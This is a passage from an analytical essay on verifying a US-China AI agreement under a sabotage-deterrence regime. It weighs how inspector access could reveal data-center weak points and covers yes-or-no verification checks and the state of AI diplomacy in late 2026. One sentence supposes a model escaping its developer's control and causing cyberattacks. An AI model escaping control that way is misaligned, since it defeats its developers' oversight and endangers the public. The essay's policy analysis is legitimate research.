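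Better analysis doesn't have to work against an agreement, however, because it also gets more out of satellite images and other intelligence that needs no permission. Suppose that in the second row of the table above, better analysis doubles what monitoring gives away, to 0.2 for every 10 points. If it also raises what satellites and spies detect unaided from 30 to 50 percent, a deal is still possible at any detection level between 61 and 81 percent. If unaided detection rises only to 35 percent, no deal is possible. Daley's loop is therefore most dangerous where better analysis adds little to outside observation, which is probably the case for work inside a laboratory.

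Who receives the data also matters. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI don't distinguish carefully enough between two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA safeguards check activity within a state. Arms control verification takes place between states, under rules they have negotiated, and ranges from the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty to the remote sensors of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

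Most of the company audits and reporting rules proposed for AI are domestic, so they reveal little to a rival. If an American laboratory's job records went to a joint US-Chinese body, the US government would have to assume that China's military might see them. A successful domestic audit can therefore show that a method works without showing that a rival would agree to it.

### When the inspector may become the attacker

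In a sabotage regime, the inspector's government has already threatened to attack the sites its inspectors visit, whereas under an ordinary treaty it might someday fight the country it inspects. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think access to the bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information, and they cite Austin Long's 2015 article "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

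The location of a large data center is rarely secret, but an inspector inside could learn which electrical transformers are hardest to replace, how the cooling system could fail and how the network connects to the outside world. This knowledge would change several quantities in the inspection game, including the success rate of sabotage. In the original example, sabotage worked 80 percent of the time and the inspector had to detect at least 62.5 percent of violations. If knowledge of the site raised the success rate to 90 percent, detecting 56 percent would be enough. Access would therefore strengthen the threat both by helping the inspector detect violations and by making sabotage more likely to work.

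Site knowledge would also make mistaken attacks more likely. In the earlier example with false alarms, an alarm left the inspector 52 percent sure of a violation, short of the 57 percent it needed to attack. If site knowledge raised the success rate to 90 percent and allowed a more precise attack that cut the inspector's own loss from sabotage (K) from 20 to 10, the inspector would need to be only 47 percent sure and would attack on the same alarm. A compliant state could therefore have good reason to refuse access even if it trusted the inspector to act rationally. The inspector could also use what it learned in a war over something else.

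Secrecy is also dangerous, though. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival with a 50 percent chance of detecting arming had a 40 percent chance of attacking when it found nothing. A state facing that risk might prefer a rival that could aim well but had little reason to attack.

A state could also accept inspection because the arrangement is meant to make both sides vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses so that each superpower stayed exposed to the other's missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how countries might similarly expose their AI projects to sabotage "by the right actors". It suggests a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines, and points to the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. It also asks whether there is a "palatable and viable version"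 of putting bombs under each other's data centers.

Exposed missiles can tempt a state to strike first, because destroying them reduces the enemy's ability to retaliate. Exposed data centers should create less of this temptation, since a state would retaliate with hackers and missiles that are mostly elsewhere. That would change if militaries came to depend on those data centers for cyberattacks or command. Mutual exposure is also unequal when one country is ahead, because the country with the weaker AI industry has less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. The leader would therefore probably resist opening its sites on equal terms. Coe and Vaynman find in their appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, so making inspections mutual does not remove the trade-off.

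*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes security that is strong against terrorists but weak against rival states. Under such security, a rival with enough access to corrupt a training run could probably also steal the model. In Gan's main example, copying the leader's methods initially supplied 81 percent of the follower's progress, so a leader that left its networks open could be shortening its own response window.

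A country could reduce this risk by securing its networks while leaving its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment exposed. Rivals could then destroy a data center without being able to steal from it. But they would lose the quiet, mild sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to begin with, and a physical attack is much more likely to provoke retaliation. Even if the networks stayed open, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that each side might run out of ways to sabotage the other as it used them and its rival strengthened its defenses.

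### Ways to reveal less

One remedy is to give access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines each of the IAEA's tools as a possible model for AI. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a neutral inspectorate would, in principle, avoid the trade-off entirely. But both states would have to believe that it would report a violation and that the other side's spies could not penetrate it. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq makes the second assurance hard to give. Under a sabotage regime, a finding of noncompliance might also lead to an air strike, so the host would have a strong reason to pressure the inspectorate, and the inspectors might hesitate to report an ambiguous result.

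Managed access limits where inspectors go and what they see. Under Daley's proposed agreement, a joint technical body would normally receive only narrow reports on chip use, and would request a visit when the evidence suggested a violation. This keeps inspectors out of most sites most of the time. But the host would be admitting them when an attack was most likely, and it could use any negotiation over access to delay them until the response window had closed.

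A third approach is to design checks that give only a yes-or-no result. The INF Treaty provides a precedent. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25. American inspectors therefore needed to know which missile was leaving the factory. According to the blog post *If you can't trust then verify*, they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

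For AI, a state could run an agreed program on its private records and prove to its rival that the result was correct. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use such methods to verify a treaty without giving up their secrets. This would protect the contents of a training run much better than a visit by human inspectors would. But it would not show that the records covered every chip, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared ones.

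Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. An inspector could ask whether a site had more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000 or 750,000 depending on the answer, and find the exact number among a million possibilities after 20 such questions. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often an inspector could ask them. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state across a whole treaty.

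These checks suit a sabotage regime fairly well for large declared sites. The threatening state already knows where the buildings are, and it can learn whether the host is complying without learning how best to damage them. The checks are weaker when one fails, because the failure could mean a secret training run or a broken sensor. Somebody has to go inside to find out which, and this again reveals the host's site to a possible attacker.

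Daley also recommends that the two countries try out monitoring methods together before they negotiate. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear tests, and its work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But that took two decades, and Daley wants short, repeated rounds for AI.

### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no inspections. They agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation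 and competition* (2026).

An incident channel could help prevent a mistaken attack. If a model escaped its developer's control, for example, a quick warning might stop the other government from treating the resulting cyberattacks as deliberate. But the recipient would still need a way to check the warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

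The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side explained how this would work. Outsiders would find such a promise very hard to verify, because the evidence lies inside each country's command systems.

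Britain wants a wider agreement, and on November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

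The independent checks in this plan apply to developers, and the four guardrails don't mention inspections between states. In Panda and McKeon's terms, the checks are closer to domestic safeguards than to arms control. They could still help later negotiators by giving them common standards and some experience of what auditors need to see. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on safety when the leaders met in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.
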